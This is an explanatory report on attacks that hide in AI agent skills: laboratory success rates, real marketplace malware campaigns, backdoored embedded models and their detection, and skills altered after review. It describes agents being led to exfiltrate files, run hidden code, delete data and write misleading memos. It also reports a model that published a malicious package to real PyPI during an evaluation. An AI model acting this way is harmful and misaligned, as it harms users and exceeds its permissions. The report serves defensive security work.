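The researchers inserted that phrase themselves, but a publisher does not control what a victim types. In practice, the success rate would also depend on how often the phrase appeared, which the study does not measure. The test used a generic coding-agent set-up, so it does not show how a commercial product's permission checks would affect the result.

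Users would have little reason to suspect these skills. With the backdoored skills installed, GPT-5.2 answered 89.3% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 73.0% for an agent with no skills. The improvement came from the skills' legitimate functions, not the backdoor. Feng and colleagues suggest that capable models may be more exposed to this attack, because the hidden code runs only if the agent completes the whole workflow, which never requires the model to agree to a harmful request.

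### Harm in the first session or a later one

A malicious skill can do harm in the first session that uses it or in a later one. *SkillHarm* tests both, with 879 attacks on 71 skills. In 687 of them, the harm comes in the first session. In the other 192, the first session only alters the installed skill, and the harm comes when a later session uses it. Fixed tests then check the state of the machine, which is more reliable than asking a language model whether the attack worked.

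The benchmark covers eight combinations of product and model. Attacks succeeded most often against GPT-5.4 in Codex, at 86.3% in the first session and 69.3% in a later one. They succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, at 27.4% and 9.4%.

Delayed attacks succeed less often because more has to go right for the attacker, but agents are worse at recognising them. Sonnet 4.6 explicitly refused 25.3% of the immediate attacks and only 2.1% of the delayed ones. When the preparation and the harm fall in separate sessions, the agent is less likely to see both together.

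Success rates can also be low because the agent rarely uses the malicious file, which is less reassuring than good judgement. In the delayed attacks on Opus 4.7, the attacker succeeded in 9.4% of all runs but in 41.5% of those in which the agent used the file, which implies that the agent used it in fewer than a quarter of runs. An agent that became better at using its skills could therefore become easier to attack, unless its safeguards improved too.

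Users may not notice the attack, because their own task can still succeed. On average, it did so 48.1% of the time after a successful immediate attack and 37.9% of the time after a successful delayed one.

The immediate attacks target files that agents had already used in at least 30% of ordinary runs, so these rates apply to a publisher who knows which parts of a skill agents use. A publisher could learn this by running the skill on their own agent. There is less evidence for the delayed attacks, which were tested on 12 pairs of tasks with a single method of changing the skill. They also require the altered files to survive into the next session, so a product that kept installed skills read-only would presumably block them.

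### Several skills that act together

An attacker can also spread the harm over several skills, each of which looks reasonable alone. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* contains 213 such cases, averaging 3.25 skills each. In one, three skills process a company's earnings call transcript. The company has 11 weeks of cash left, and its auditor doubts that it can survive. The agent's memo gives a buy or hold recommendation and mentions neither fact.

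The researchers kept only cases in which the attack had already worked, then ran each one three times on 24 combinations of product and model. The attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time on average. This figure measures how well working attacks carry over to other agents, and is weak evidence of how often a new attempt would succeed. Existing scanners passed most of the altered skills. Restoring any one skill in a set of three to its unaltered version cut the success rate to between 13% and 18%, so a defender doesn't have to find every altered skill.

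*Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* describes an attack that tries to make an agent send a file outside the task's limits, run a remote script, delete a file the user wanted to keep, or write false output. The attack chains skills that mislead the agent about what the user has approved. Across six models, agents took the unwanted action in 512 of 690 attempts (74.2%), with rates from 59.1% for Grok 4.5 to 84.3% for GPT-5.4. The researchers tested two alternatives only on GPT-5.4, where the rate fell to 17.4% when they merged the same workflow into a single skill and to 3.5% when they used a direct malicious instruction.

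A skill can also waste the victim's money by making the agent repeat its work. In the paper's tests, agents used between 2.2 and 36.4 times as many tokens as usual, depending on the model.

A short proof in the paper explains why misleading an agent about permission is so effective. Suppose the agent decides whether an action is allowed by looking only at a record that an earlier skill had it write. Let FA be the chance that it allows a forbidden action, and FD the chance that it refuses a permitted one. Then

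FA + FD ≥ 1 − TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the record differs between the two situations. It runs from 0, when the record gives no clue, to 1, when the record always settles the matter. At TV = 0, an agent that allows only 10% of forbidden actions must refuse 90% of permitted ones. Better judgement can't help, because the information isn't there.

The agent can escape this limit by going back to the user's original request. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to do so, the attack rate fell from 84.3% to 59.1%. The share of checks it passed on harmless tasks also fell, from 86.7% to 56.3%, which most users probably wouldn't accept.

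### What the success rates take for granted

The table compares where each study's trials begin and which outcome it counts. Where possible, rates are given as a range from the most resistant model or set-up to the least.

| Study | Already true when the trial begins | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues, choice test | The agent sees two versions of one skill | It picks the attacker's version | 77.6% on average |
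| Wen and colleagues | The marketplace lists the attacker's copy | The agent finds and picks it | 60.0–86.1% |
| Schmotz and colleagues, plainly harmful cases | The agent has the skill | It carries out the instruction | 8.5–68.3% |
| Fujinuma and colleagues, no added defence | The agent has the skill | It attempts the action | 12.2–52.5% |
| Qu and colleagues | The agent has loaded the skill | Malicious code runs | 2.3–27.1% |
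| Feng and colleagues | The agent has the skill and the request contains the phrase | Hidden code runs | 26.7–97.2% |
| *SkillHarm*, first session | The agent has the skill | The harm has occurred | 27.4–86.3% |
| *SkillHarm*, later session | The agent has the skill and a later task reuses it | The harm has occurred | 9.4–69.3% |
| *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* | The agent has all the skills, and the attack has worked before | A model judges that the harm occurred | 74.2–100% |
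| *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* | The agent has all the skills, which suit its task | The unwanted action occurs | 59.1–84.3% |

An attack's success rate can vary greatly with the choice of attacks, even for the same model in the same product. GPT-5.4 in Codex ran the malicious code from 3.8% of the skills that Qu and colleagues made, or 9.8% leaving out errors, while 86.3% of the immediate attacks in *SkillHarm* succeeded against it. The test tasks may explain part of the gap. *SkillHarm* fits its attacks to realistic tasks and to files that agents use, whereas Qu and colleagues gave every skill the same two-sentence request with the skill's description filled in.

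None of these studies follows a skill from a marketplace listing to harm. If GPT-5.4 picked a malicious skill 74% of the time, as Wen and colleagues found, and then behaved as it did in one of the two Codex tests, multiplying the rates gives an overall chance of 3% to 64%. This estimate doesn't account for whether the marketplace would admit the skill. It also assumes that the agent searches the marketplace itself, while many agents use only what their owner has installed.

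Within single studies, the larger Claude models tend to resist attacks best. In *SkillHarm*, immediate attacks worked on Opus 4.7 about half as often as on Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.7's caution also reduced the share of tasks it completed, from 61.4% with clean skills to 47.6% with malicious ones. However, size does not reliably predict resistance. Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model that Schmotz and colleagues tested, followed far fewer plainly harmful instructions than Sonnet 4.5 did (8.5% against 46.3%). Newer versions don't always improve much either. Immediate attacks in Codex succeeded 86.3% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 81.4% with GPT-5.5.

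How much the product matters seems to depend on the kind of harm. GLM-4.7's execution rate varied elevenfold between products in the poisoned-documentation tests, but no model's rate varied by more than six percentage points in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*. A likely reason is that many of the combined attacks only change what the agent writes in its answer. A sandbox or a permission prompt can stop a command, but it can't stop the agent from leaving a warning out of a memo.

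Most of these experiments ran real agent products in test environments, without a real user who might become suspicious and stop the agent, so *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* describes its rates as a stress test and not a forecast. Saha and colleagues cite real campaigns that spread malware through published skills. Real attackers can also keep revising a skill until it works, while most of the tests above used a fixed version of each attack.

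## What attacks have been found in public skill marketplaces?

Criminals were publishing malicious skills within four months of the format's launch. Most of the cases researchers have confirmed are ordinary malware, usually programs that steal passwords. A few accounts published most of these skills.

### ClawHavoc

OpenClaw's users get most of their skills from ClawHub, the agent's own marketplace. In early 2026 anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, with almost no security review. *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account. The next day Koi, another security company, published an audit of every skill on ClawHub and named the campaign. The audit, *ClawHavoc: 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by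 the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026), reports 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and 335 of the malicious ones seemed to belong to one campaign.

The attackers presented their skills as tools people were already looking for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills with names similar to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool. In professional-looking documentation, the attackers told users to install malware, described as a helper program, from another website before using the skill.

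The attackers didn't need a flaw in OpenClaw or a stolen account. They probably didn't write the Mac malware either, since Koi identified it as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions, personal files, the SSH keys developers use to log in to servers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Windows users got a trojan that could record what they typed.

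Accounts differ on whether the attacks fooled the user or the agent. Antiy describes victims who followed the setup steps themselves, while Guo and colleagues describe an agent that installs the fake helper on the user's behalf. The same text could fool either one. But when users installed the helper themselves, the agent's resistance to malicious instructions made no difference.

The six skills that Koi left out of the campaign were more varied. Two were working market-search tools that also gave the attacker remote control of the machine. A weather skill sent out the agent's configuration file, which can hold keys to paid AI services. The other three relied on a fake login tool.

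ClawHub's maintainers removed malicious skills by hand and added a reporting feature that hid any skill reported by three or more users. On 5 February, however, Antiy found that 60 packages from one of the accounts were still available, with 14,285 downloads in total. *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, by Snyk, which sells software security tools, describes a listing that ClawHub removed on 3 February and a variant that was still active under a slightly different name.

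OpenClaw then announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would scan every skill published on ClawHub. The marketplace approves skills rated benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks downloads of malicious ones, and repeats the scan daily. Scanning starts only after a skill is published. OpenClaw said the scan was "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in plain language may not match any known malware.

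Between February and May, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Three spread password-stealing malware for Macs, one of them from a server that the original campaign had used. The other two made money through the agent's actions. One posed as a financial adviser and recommended products through links that paid its publisher. The other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in a scheme that let the publisher buy a new token first, at the lowest price. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts.

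### Why the ClawHavoc counts range from 230 to 1,184

The totals grew as the campaign went on, but they also count different things. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports more than 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. Koi found 341 among the skills in the marketplace at the time of its audit. On 2 February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported 314 malicious skills from the most active account alone.

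Antiy counted at least 1,184 malicious packages on ClawHub as of 5 February. The count covers the marketplace's whole upload history, including packages already removed, so a user browsing on any given day would have found fewer. Two accounts, with 677 and 390 packages, were responsible for 90% of the total. Antiy defined the ClawHavoc campaign more broadly than Koi did, since its examples include two of the six skills that Koi had set apart.

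Koi updated its own count to 824 on 16 February, by which time ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The count had more than doubled, but as a share of the marketplace it had fallen from 12% to less than 8%. If the 824 includes skills that ClawHub had already removed, those still available made up an even smaller share.

### The July 2026 campaign on skills.sh

Vercel, the web company that proposed the shared plugin format, also runs a public skill registry called skills.sh. In July 2026 an attacker used it to target people who work with two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, by an AI security company, gives the order of events for the Paperclip skills:

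1. On 2 July the attacker set up a GitHub organisation with a name close to Paperclip's and copied the whole public project into it, including its skills.
2. On 5 July skills.sh showed the first installations. The skills were still exact copies of the originals.
3. On 6 July the attacker added malicious code to the copied Paperclip program but left the skills alone.
4. On 11 July the attacker added malicious setup instructions to the skills, which were eighth on the registry's trending list that day.
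5. Late on 1 August Zenity noticed the skills. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

The skills were harmless when they first appeared and changed six days later, although the publisher had impersonated Paperclip from the start. The attacker went from publishing access to post-review access just by updating their own listing.

The malware searched for developers' credentials, including SSH keys, cloud accounts, database passwords and the tokens used to publish software. A thief could use those tokens to tamper with other people's packages. The same attacker also placed two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python software. Defenders caught the first package in under two hours and the second within an hour, but the malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks.

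By 2 August the registry showed more than 1.7 million installations for the Paperclip skills. This isn't a count of victims, because Vercel counts installations rather than people and the total adds together all the skills in the family. Several skills had counts near 300,000, so if most users installed the whole set, it was installed roughly 300,000 times. Some installations date from before 11 July, when the skills were still clean. The attacker might also have inflated the counts.

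After a skill was installed, the malware ran only if the agent opened the setup instructions, typically because the user wanted Paperclip installed, and then carried them out. Zenity advises users to treat a machine as compromised if the malware ran, and otherwise to investigate. Zenity does not know how many people lost credentials. A new skill could plausibly spread widely, since a harmless fake one made by AIR Security reportedly reached 26,000 agents (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

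Removing a listing doesn't remove the skill from machines that already have it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users have to delete those copies themselves, and Zenity warns that copies may also remain in other repositories and catalogues.

Copies did survive in a separate campaign, which had been publishing look-alikes of popular coding skills since July. AIR Security found the campaign's malware in 487 public repositories on 26 November, after the original account had gone, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). Of these, 413 were forks, which are copies that GitHub users make of other people's repositories. Another 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had changed them with a stolen GitHub token. This post-review access is more serious than in the Paperclip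 case because the developers were honest. At least one of the 487 repositories offered a fake video game instead of a skill, so the figure is not a count of malicious skills.

### How common are malicious skills?

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough published count of malicious skills. In January 2026, the researchers collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp, two registries that index skills hosted on GitHub. They searched the code and instructions for suspicious patterns, partly with a language model, and flagged 4,287 skills. They then ran each flagged skill in an isolated container with fake credentials to see whether it would try to send them anywhere. Of these skills, 762 behaved suspiciously. Two of the researchers reviewed them all and confirmed 157 as malicious, and the registries later removed all 157.

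The share of skills flagged in this study fell from 4.4% after the pattern search to 0.8% after the test run and 0.16% after human review. Only the last figure can reasonably be treated as a count of malicious skills, and it is probably too low, because the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern and stopped each test run after a minute.

Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh in early February, and its reviewers confirmed 76 malicious payloads. The article's headline reports 1,467 malicious payloads, but according to its results, that is the number of skills with any security flaw, such as a password the skill's author left in by mistake. VirusTotal also distinguishes carelessly written skills from deliberate malware, and found many of both.

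*ClawdPwned*, another audit of ClawHub, identified 49 of 2,556 skills as likely to be malicious. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories. Over the first half of 2026, the number ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000, and the number it considered suspicious rose from about 10,000 to more than 25,000. This rise partly reflects the growth of the marketplaces, so it doesn't mean that a typical skill became five times as likely to be malicious.

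| Count | Skills examined | Basis for calling a skill malicious | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, about 1 February | 2,857 on ClawHub | Audit, with findings checked by a researcher | 341 | 11.9% |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh | Scan, then human review | 76 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub | Audit against a standard list of AI risks | 49 (likely) | 1.9% |
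| Liu and colleagues, January | 98,380 on two GitHub indexes | Scan, test run, then human review | 157 | 0.16% |
| ESET, first half of 2026, in Palmer | 900,000 in public repositories | Blocked by ESET | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% |

Unit 42 cites a higher estimate from the security company Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks.

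Much of this spread comes from bulk uploads, through which one person can greatly change the percentage of malicious listings. Koi audited ClawHub right after the mass upload of 31 January. Without the 335 skills from that campaign, its count would be 6 in 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to the results from the two largest samples. Snyk counts a malicious skill again each time someone republishes it under a new name or account, so its figure also depends on how often attackers do this. Liu and colleagues traced 54.1% of their confirmed cases to one actor, who published skills impersonating well-known brands.

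The percentage of skills that are malicious also depends on the size of the marketplace. ClawHub had fewer than 2,000 skills in January, and Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) covers nearly 50,000 ClawHub skills in April. The same few hundred malicious skills would have been a large part of the marketplace in January but less than 1% of it in April.

These percentages don't measure a user's chance of installing a malicious skill. Snyk writes that someone who installed a skill in the past month has a 13% chance of having one with a critical flaw, but this would hold only if people picked skills at random. Snyk's scanner found no malicious code, suspicious downloads or prompt injection among the top 100 skills on skills.sh. In February, popularity looked like a fairly good sign of safety, but in July the Paperclip copies reached the same registry's trending list, so attackers can gain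 popularity too.

### How real attacks compare with laboratory ones

Guo and colleagues collected 703 real malicious skills for *MalSkillBench*. These give a good picture of what attackers publish, but they can't be used to estimate how common malicious skills are, because the collection includes only malicious examples. A fake prerequisite like the one in ClawHavoc appeared in 86.3% of them, and 81% came from two accounts. The real cases cover very few of the test set's 108 attack combinations. A scanner that recognised fake prerequisites and little else could do well on this sample.

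Guo and colleagues report that prompt injection is nearly absent from their real-world sample, while Snyk reports it in 91% of its confirmed cases. The two teams seem to classify similar skills differently. Snyk's definition of prompt injection includes deceptive instructions outside the skill's stated purpose, and in one of Snyk's published examples, its scanner applies the label to a fake prerequisite. Guo and colleagues generally classify a fake prerequisite as impersonation of a software dependency, although they also use one elsewhere in the paper to illustrate prompt injection. Whatever the label, the usual goal was to get a conventional malicious program onto the computer.

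The laboratory attacks in the previous section mostly depend on the agent's behaviour. There is little sign of marketplace skills that wait for a particular phrase or work only in combination. A criminal who wants passwords can more simply upload several hundred near-identical skills and wait for some users to follow the setup steps. Bulk uploading also helps attackers get skills into a marketplace and get them found there, two steps that most laboratory studies skip.

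Subtler attacks could also be missing from the counts because nobody has detected them. Liu and colleagues built their search patterns partly from documented incidents, and their test runs looked for signs such as stolen credentials and unexpected network connections. A skill that quietly biased an agent's advice would produce neither of these signs.

A few real attacks already depend on the agent. Besides the skill that steered users toward paid links, Guo and colleagues found a small group of skills that interfered with the agent's identity or how it prioritizes instructions. Liu and colleagues found that malicious skills tended to either steal data through code or manipulate the agent through instructions, and seldom did both.

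## What changes when a skill contains its own machine-learning model?

The malicious skills researchers have confirmed in marketplaces cause harm through text and code that a reviewer can read. A skill can also include a machine-learning model that its scripts run for one narrow job, like the receipt sorter in the expense-report example. Running a small model on the user's own computer can be cheaper than using the agent's language model to sort every receipt, and the receipts don't have to go to an outside service.

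An attacker can put a backdoor in a skill's embedded model without changing the agent's own language model. This takes only publishing access, whereas backdooring the agent's model would require interfering with the company that trains it or getting the victim to switch models. The embedded backdoor affects only the tasks that use the skill, while one in the agent's model would affect every task. The agent's safety training is little help, because the agent runs what looks like a normal script and never receives a malicious instruction that it could refuse.

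### Dangerous files and dangerous weights

Some model files can run code as soon as a program opens them. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, works this way. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call other code, so a malicious file can run an attacker's code before the model processes any input. *PickleBall* (2025) notes that Hugging Face, the largest public repository of trained models, hosts malicious pickle files. *PickleBall* also surveyed popular Hugging Face repositories through March 2025 and found that pickle models were still common and that their monthly downloads were rising.

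A model saved as a pickle file can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. A marketplace can prevent this fairly simply by refusing pickle files and requiring a format such as SafeTensors, which stores a model's numbers without any executable code.

A safe file format does not prevent a backdoor in the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds to its input. *BadSkill*, which Tie and colleagues published in April 2026, is about such backdoors, and its main model was stored in one such format, SafeTensors.

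### The BadSkill experiment

The attacker in *BadSkill* trains the embedded model, designs the skill (including how it reads a user's request), and publishes the package through the normal channel. They know how the marketplace packages skills and how people typically use that kind of skill, but they can't see the victim's prompts, conversation history or settings.

When a user makes a request, the agent's language model picks the skill as usual. The skill passes the request's details to its embedded model, which checks whether they meet the attacker's condition. The skill does its advertised job unless they do, in which case it runs a hidden action. In the experiment, this action only wrote a harmless marker file.

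Tie and colleagues built backdoored versions of eight skills for everyday jobs such as summarising text, converting units and drafting emails, and added five clean skills as controls. They repeated the experiment with eight open models from five families, ranging from 494 million to 7.1 billion parameters. The test set had 396 requests that met the attacker's condition and 571 that didn't.

The average attack success rate across the eight skills ranged from 97.5% with Phi-3.5-mini to 99.5% with InternLM2.5-1.8B. Model size made almost no difference. These rates are high partly because the model only has to recognise a condition it was trained to recognise. A line of ordinary code could do the same without error, but the attacker benefits from using a model because nobody can read the condition in it.

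The backdoored skills behaved correctly on at least 95.8% of ordinary requests in each of the 40 combinations of model and skill that the paper reports, and 21 combinations had no errors. An error here means that the skill ran its hidden action when it shouldn't have. The lowest score, for a note-tidying skill with the smallest model, is consistent with 2 errors in 48 requests. At that rate, a tester who ran 50 ordinary requests would have about an 88% chance of triggering the hidden action at least once. The same test could miss the backdoor in other combinations, since Yi-1.5-6B made no errors on four of the five skills with published figures.

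The researchers also tested whether small changes to the text of a request would stop the attack, but only on the smallest model. With unchanged requests, the attack succeeded 98.9% of the time.

| Change to the request | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Words swapped (10%) | 95.4% |
| Characters inserted (5%) | 94.2% |
| Characters deleted (5%) | 92.3% |
| Typos (5%) | 88.6% |
| Typos (10%) | 80.7% |

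A product therefore can't rely on scrambling its inputs as a defence. The heavier typos also made the unit converter run its hidden action on 11.5% of ordinary requests.

The study used a simulation modelled on OpenClaw, not a real agent product, and tested only in English. It included no defences or harmful actions, so it can't show whether a permission prompt or a sandbox would limit the damage. It also doesn't measure how often real users would meet the attacker's condition. An attacker faces a trade-off, since a common condition would expose the skill quickly and a rare one would seldom do harm.

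### What a reviewer can learn

A reviewer who reads the skill's text and scripts can see that a model is present, how large it is, what format it uses, what the scripts send to it and what they do with its answer. The reviewer can't tell from the weights which inputs will produce which answers, so Tie and colleagues expect code review to reveal little.

In *BadSkill*, only the condition that triggers the hidden action is in the model's weights. The action itself is a branch in the skill's code, where a reviewer could find it. The embedded model also does nothing for the user, and a careful reviewer might well ask why a unit converter needs a 1.9 GB language model that only answers yes or no. SkillTrojan, the backdoor that Feng and colleagues built, is entirely in code, so a reviewer could in principle find its condition too.

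A model that does useful work in the skill would be harder to question. If a model that sorts receipts put certain ones in the wrong category, the harm would come from its output, and the surrounding code could contain nothing malicious. Reading the code would help least in this case, which *BadSkill* doesn't test.

ClawHub's automated checks have a similar limitation. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of scanner. One matches patterns in code and text, VirusTotal compares files with known malware, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector analyses a skill's instructions and declared capabilities. The marketplace now gives its scanners the complete package, so they would receive a model file, but none of the three is designed to work out what the weights do.

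### Verified origin and behavioural testing

Tie and colleagues recommend verifying where a model came from, testing its behaviour and monitoring the skill while it runs. They present these as ideas for future work and did not try them out.

Verifying a model's origin works well if the skill uses an unmodified model from a known developer, because a reviewer can detect any tampering by comparing the file with the developer's original. It works badly against the attacker in *BadSkill*, who trained the model and is its genuine publisher. Knowing who published the model might still help investigators after an attack or deter an attacker with a reputation to lose.

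Behavioural testing can reveal the hidden action only if a test input meets the attacker's condition or is close enough to trigger the action by mistake. The difficulty depends on what inputs the model receives. If a skill passes its model three settings with ten permitted values each, a tester could run all 1,000 combinations. Free text has far too many possible inputs to test them all. A marketplace could make testing easier by requiring authors to list the values an embedded model accepts and make the skill reject all others.

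Monitoring can stop some attacks without identifying the condition that triggers them. If a unit converter tries to open a network connection, a sandbox can block the attempt. But a wrong answer from the model would get through because it looks like normal output.

### Can scanners find backdoors in small models?

The broadest evidence on detecting backdoors comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began work in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares two main methods. Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a reference set of models. Trigger inversion works backward to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes much more computing power, but it was arguably the programme's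 most successful method, especially as models grew.

In some ways embedded models should be easier to check than chatbots, because they are small and many only choose between a few labels. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that traditional trigger inversion has to try each possible target output, which is impractical when the output can be any sequence of words. A model that answers yes or no has only two possible outputs. Methods that researchers have largely stopped using on chatbots might therefore work on a model like the one in *BadSkill*, though nobody has published such a test.

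Reese and colleagues found that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem, but a marketplace can reject a suspicious model instead of repairing it. False alarms are a bigger concern. The programme found that models can learn exploitable shortcuts from their training data without any attacker, so a scanner may flag a flawed model that nobody has tampered with.

A recent result on detecting backdoors in small language models is encouraging. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how further training changed a model's weights with the changes in clean models. The method detected every backdoor in the paper, across SmolLM2, GPT-2 and Qwen models. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate than the rest. After a correction for the size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50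 backdoored models in that run.

Six clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A check that wrongly flagged one clean model in three would still pass six in a row about 9% of the time. The threshold for Qwen, the family that supplied *BadSkill*'s main model, is based on a single clean model. A marketplace would also receive models from thousands of authors with different data and training settings, and the first version of the method failed on that kind of variation.

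*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that its scanner, which gets no information about the backdoor in advance, labelled clean models suspicious. The paper did not measure the scanner's accuracy on models beyond those used to develop it, and warns that the results don't show that the scanner can safely approve clean models.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner as a practical tool for finding backdoors in open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. The scanner gets the suspect model to generate text, which may reproduce parts of any poisoned training data, and then tests recurring phrases as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models backdoored to write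 insecure code.

This approach is hard to apply to *BadSkill*, whose models output a score instead of text. It can also work poorly on models that do write text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) took 512 samples from a model whose backdoor responded to a topic rather than a fixed phrase, and only one was related to the backdoor.

Some embedded models may be adapters, small add-ons that change how a larger model behaves. PEFTGuard learns to detect backdoored adapters from clean and backdoored examples, and the survey reports near-perfect accuracy on the test set for that task. *LoRAScan* (2026) checks each input as it arrives, so a product could use it after installation. Its tests cover 75 backdoored adapters, some with multi-part triggers. Neither detector was built for a complete model like the one in *BadSkill*.

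### Are there skills like this in use?

Nobody seems to have counted the skills that contain a model. *SkillsBench* (2026) examined 767,430 skill packages and found that 59.9% consisted of a single file. The median package was 7.2 KB, although the largest exceeded 1.6 GB. The paper lists text and code as the most common file types but gives no figure for model files. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced the dependencies of 1.43 million skills and sorted them into other skills, software packages and outside services, with no separate category for models. Embedded models are probably rare, but these studies don't show how rare.

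Marketplace rules also limit what an attacker could publish. Under an earlier version of OpenClaw's *Skill format*, ClawHub accepted only text-based files, which ruled out ordinary model files. The current version allows any regular file but limits the whole package to 50 MB. OpenAI's *Submission errors* limits a compressed plugin to 100 MB. The smallest model in *BadSkill* is 1.9 GB. Even at four bits per parameter, a common form of heavy compression, it would need about 250 MB, which exceeds both limits.

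As tested, *BadSkill* would not fit in either catalogue. Much smaller models, such as a simple classifier of a few megabytes, would fit, but the study doesn't show how well the attack works on those. Skills that people copy straight from a code repository don't have to meet these limits. A skill could also download its model after installation, which would give whoever controls the download post-review access.

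No real-world attack through a backdoored model in a skill is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because the usual scanners don't test model weights and victims might never connect the harm to the model. Still, criminals have had little reason to backdoor models while fake setup instructions keep working.

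## What if a skill changes after it has been checked?

A reviewer can judge only what exists at the time of the review. An attacker with post-review access acts later, while the approval still stands, so there may have been nothing malicious for the reviewer to find.

An attacker can get this access in four ways, which differ in whose reputation they use and whether the skill's own files change.

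| Route | Whose trust the attacker inherits | Do the skill's own files change? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone takes over the publisher's account or repository | The honest publisher's | Yes |
| The publisher changes the skill | Their own, earned while the skill was harmless | Yes |
| Someone replaces a software library that the skill uses | The skill publisher's and the library's | No |
| Someone rewrites a web page or tool description that the skill relies on | The skill publisher's, and that of whoever seems to run the page or tool | No |

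The last column matters most for defence. If the files change, a product can detect the change by comparing the new copy with the approved one. If they don't, the two copies are identical, so a defender has to check whatever the skill relies on.

### When the skill's own files change

An attacker who steals a publisher's account reaches users who already trust the skill. The attackers who spread look-alike coding skills got into some honest developers' projects this way, using a stolen GitHub token.

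An attacker can take over some skills without stealing anything. Many skill listings only point to a repository on GitHub, and a GitHub username becomes available again when its owner changes it. Whoever registers the old name can then receive the download requests for any skill that still points there. CraftedSignal (2026) describes a study that found 121 skills depending on seven such repositories. The most popular skill had over 2,000 downloads. *Plugin4Shell*, from the security company AIR, gives much larger figures for skills taken over through their repositories (925 skills and 134,000 agents), but these are the company's own numbers.

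A publisher can also attack their own users by changing a skill, as with the cloned Paperclip skills on skills.sh, which were harmless for their first six days. Automatic updates make this easier because they install the new version before users have a chance to look at it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex both update plugins automatically by default. This is a reasonable default for ordinary software because it delivers security fixes quickly, but malicious versions arrive just as quickly.

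### When a library changes

In January 2026 SafeDep demonstrated the third route with a code-formatting skill. The skill's script uses an outside library without naming a version, so the script downloads the newest version each time it runs. The library in the demonstration was harmless, but whoever controls it could publish a malicious version at any time, and every later run of the skill would execute that version with the agent's permissions.

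SafeDep didn't measure a success rate, but that matters less here than it would for attacks that work through instructions. Once the agent runs the script, ordinary software fetches and runs the library, so the model gets no malicious text it could refuse.

A reviewer could notice the missing version number, but it is weak evidence of bad intent. Python's rules for such scripts recommend naming a version without requiring it, and an honest author may not have bothered. That author's skill is still vulnerable if somebody later takes over the library.

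SafeDep also lists a variant in which a skill names a library that doesn't exist, sometimes because a language model made up the name. The first person to register that name can run code on every machine that uses the skill. Trent describes a related case that didn't involve a skill. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5, during a security evaluation, had found setup instructions naming a Python package that didn't exist. The model believed it was in a simulation and published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

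### When an outside page changes

AIR tested the fourth route on real users in June 2026. Its skill, aimed at people who don't program, offered to build landing pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, retraced the test from public GitHub records and found no malicious line in the skill's instructions. For setup help, the skill sent the agent to a documentation page that AIR controlled.

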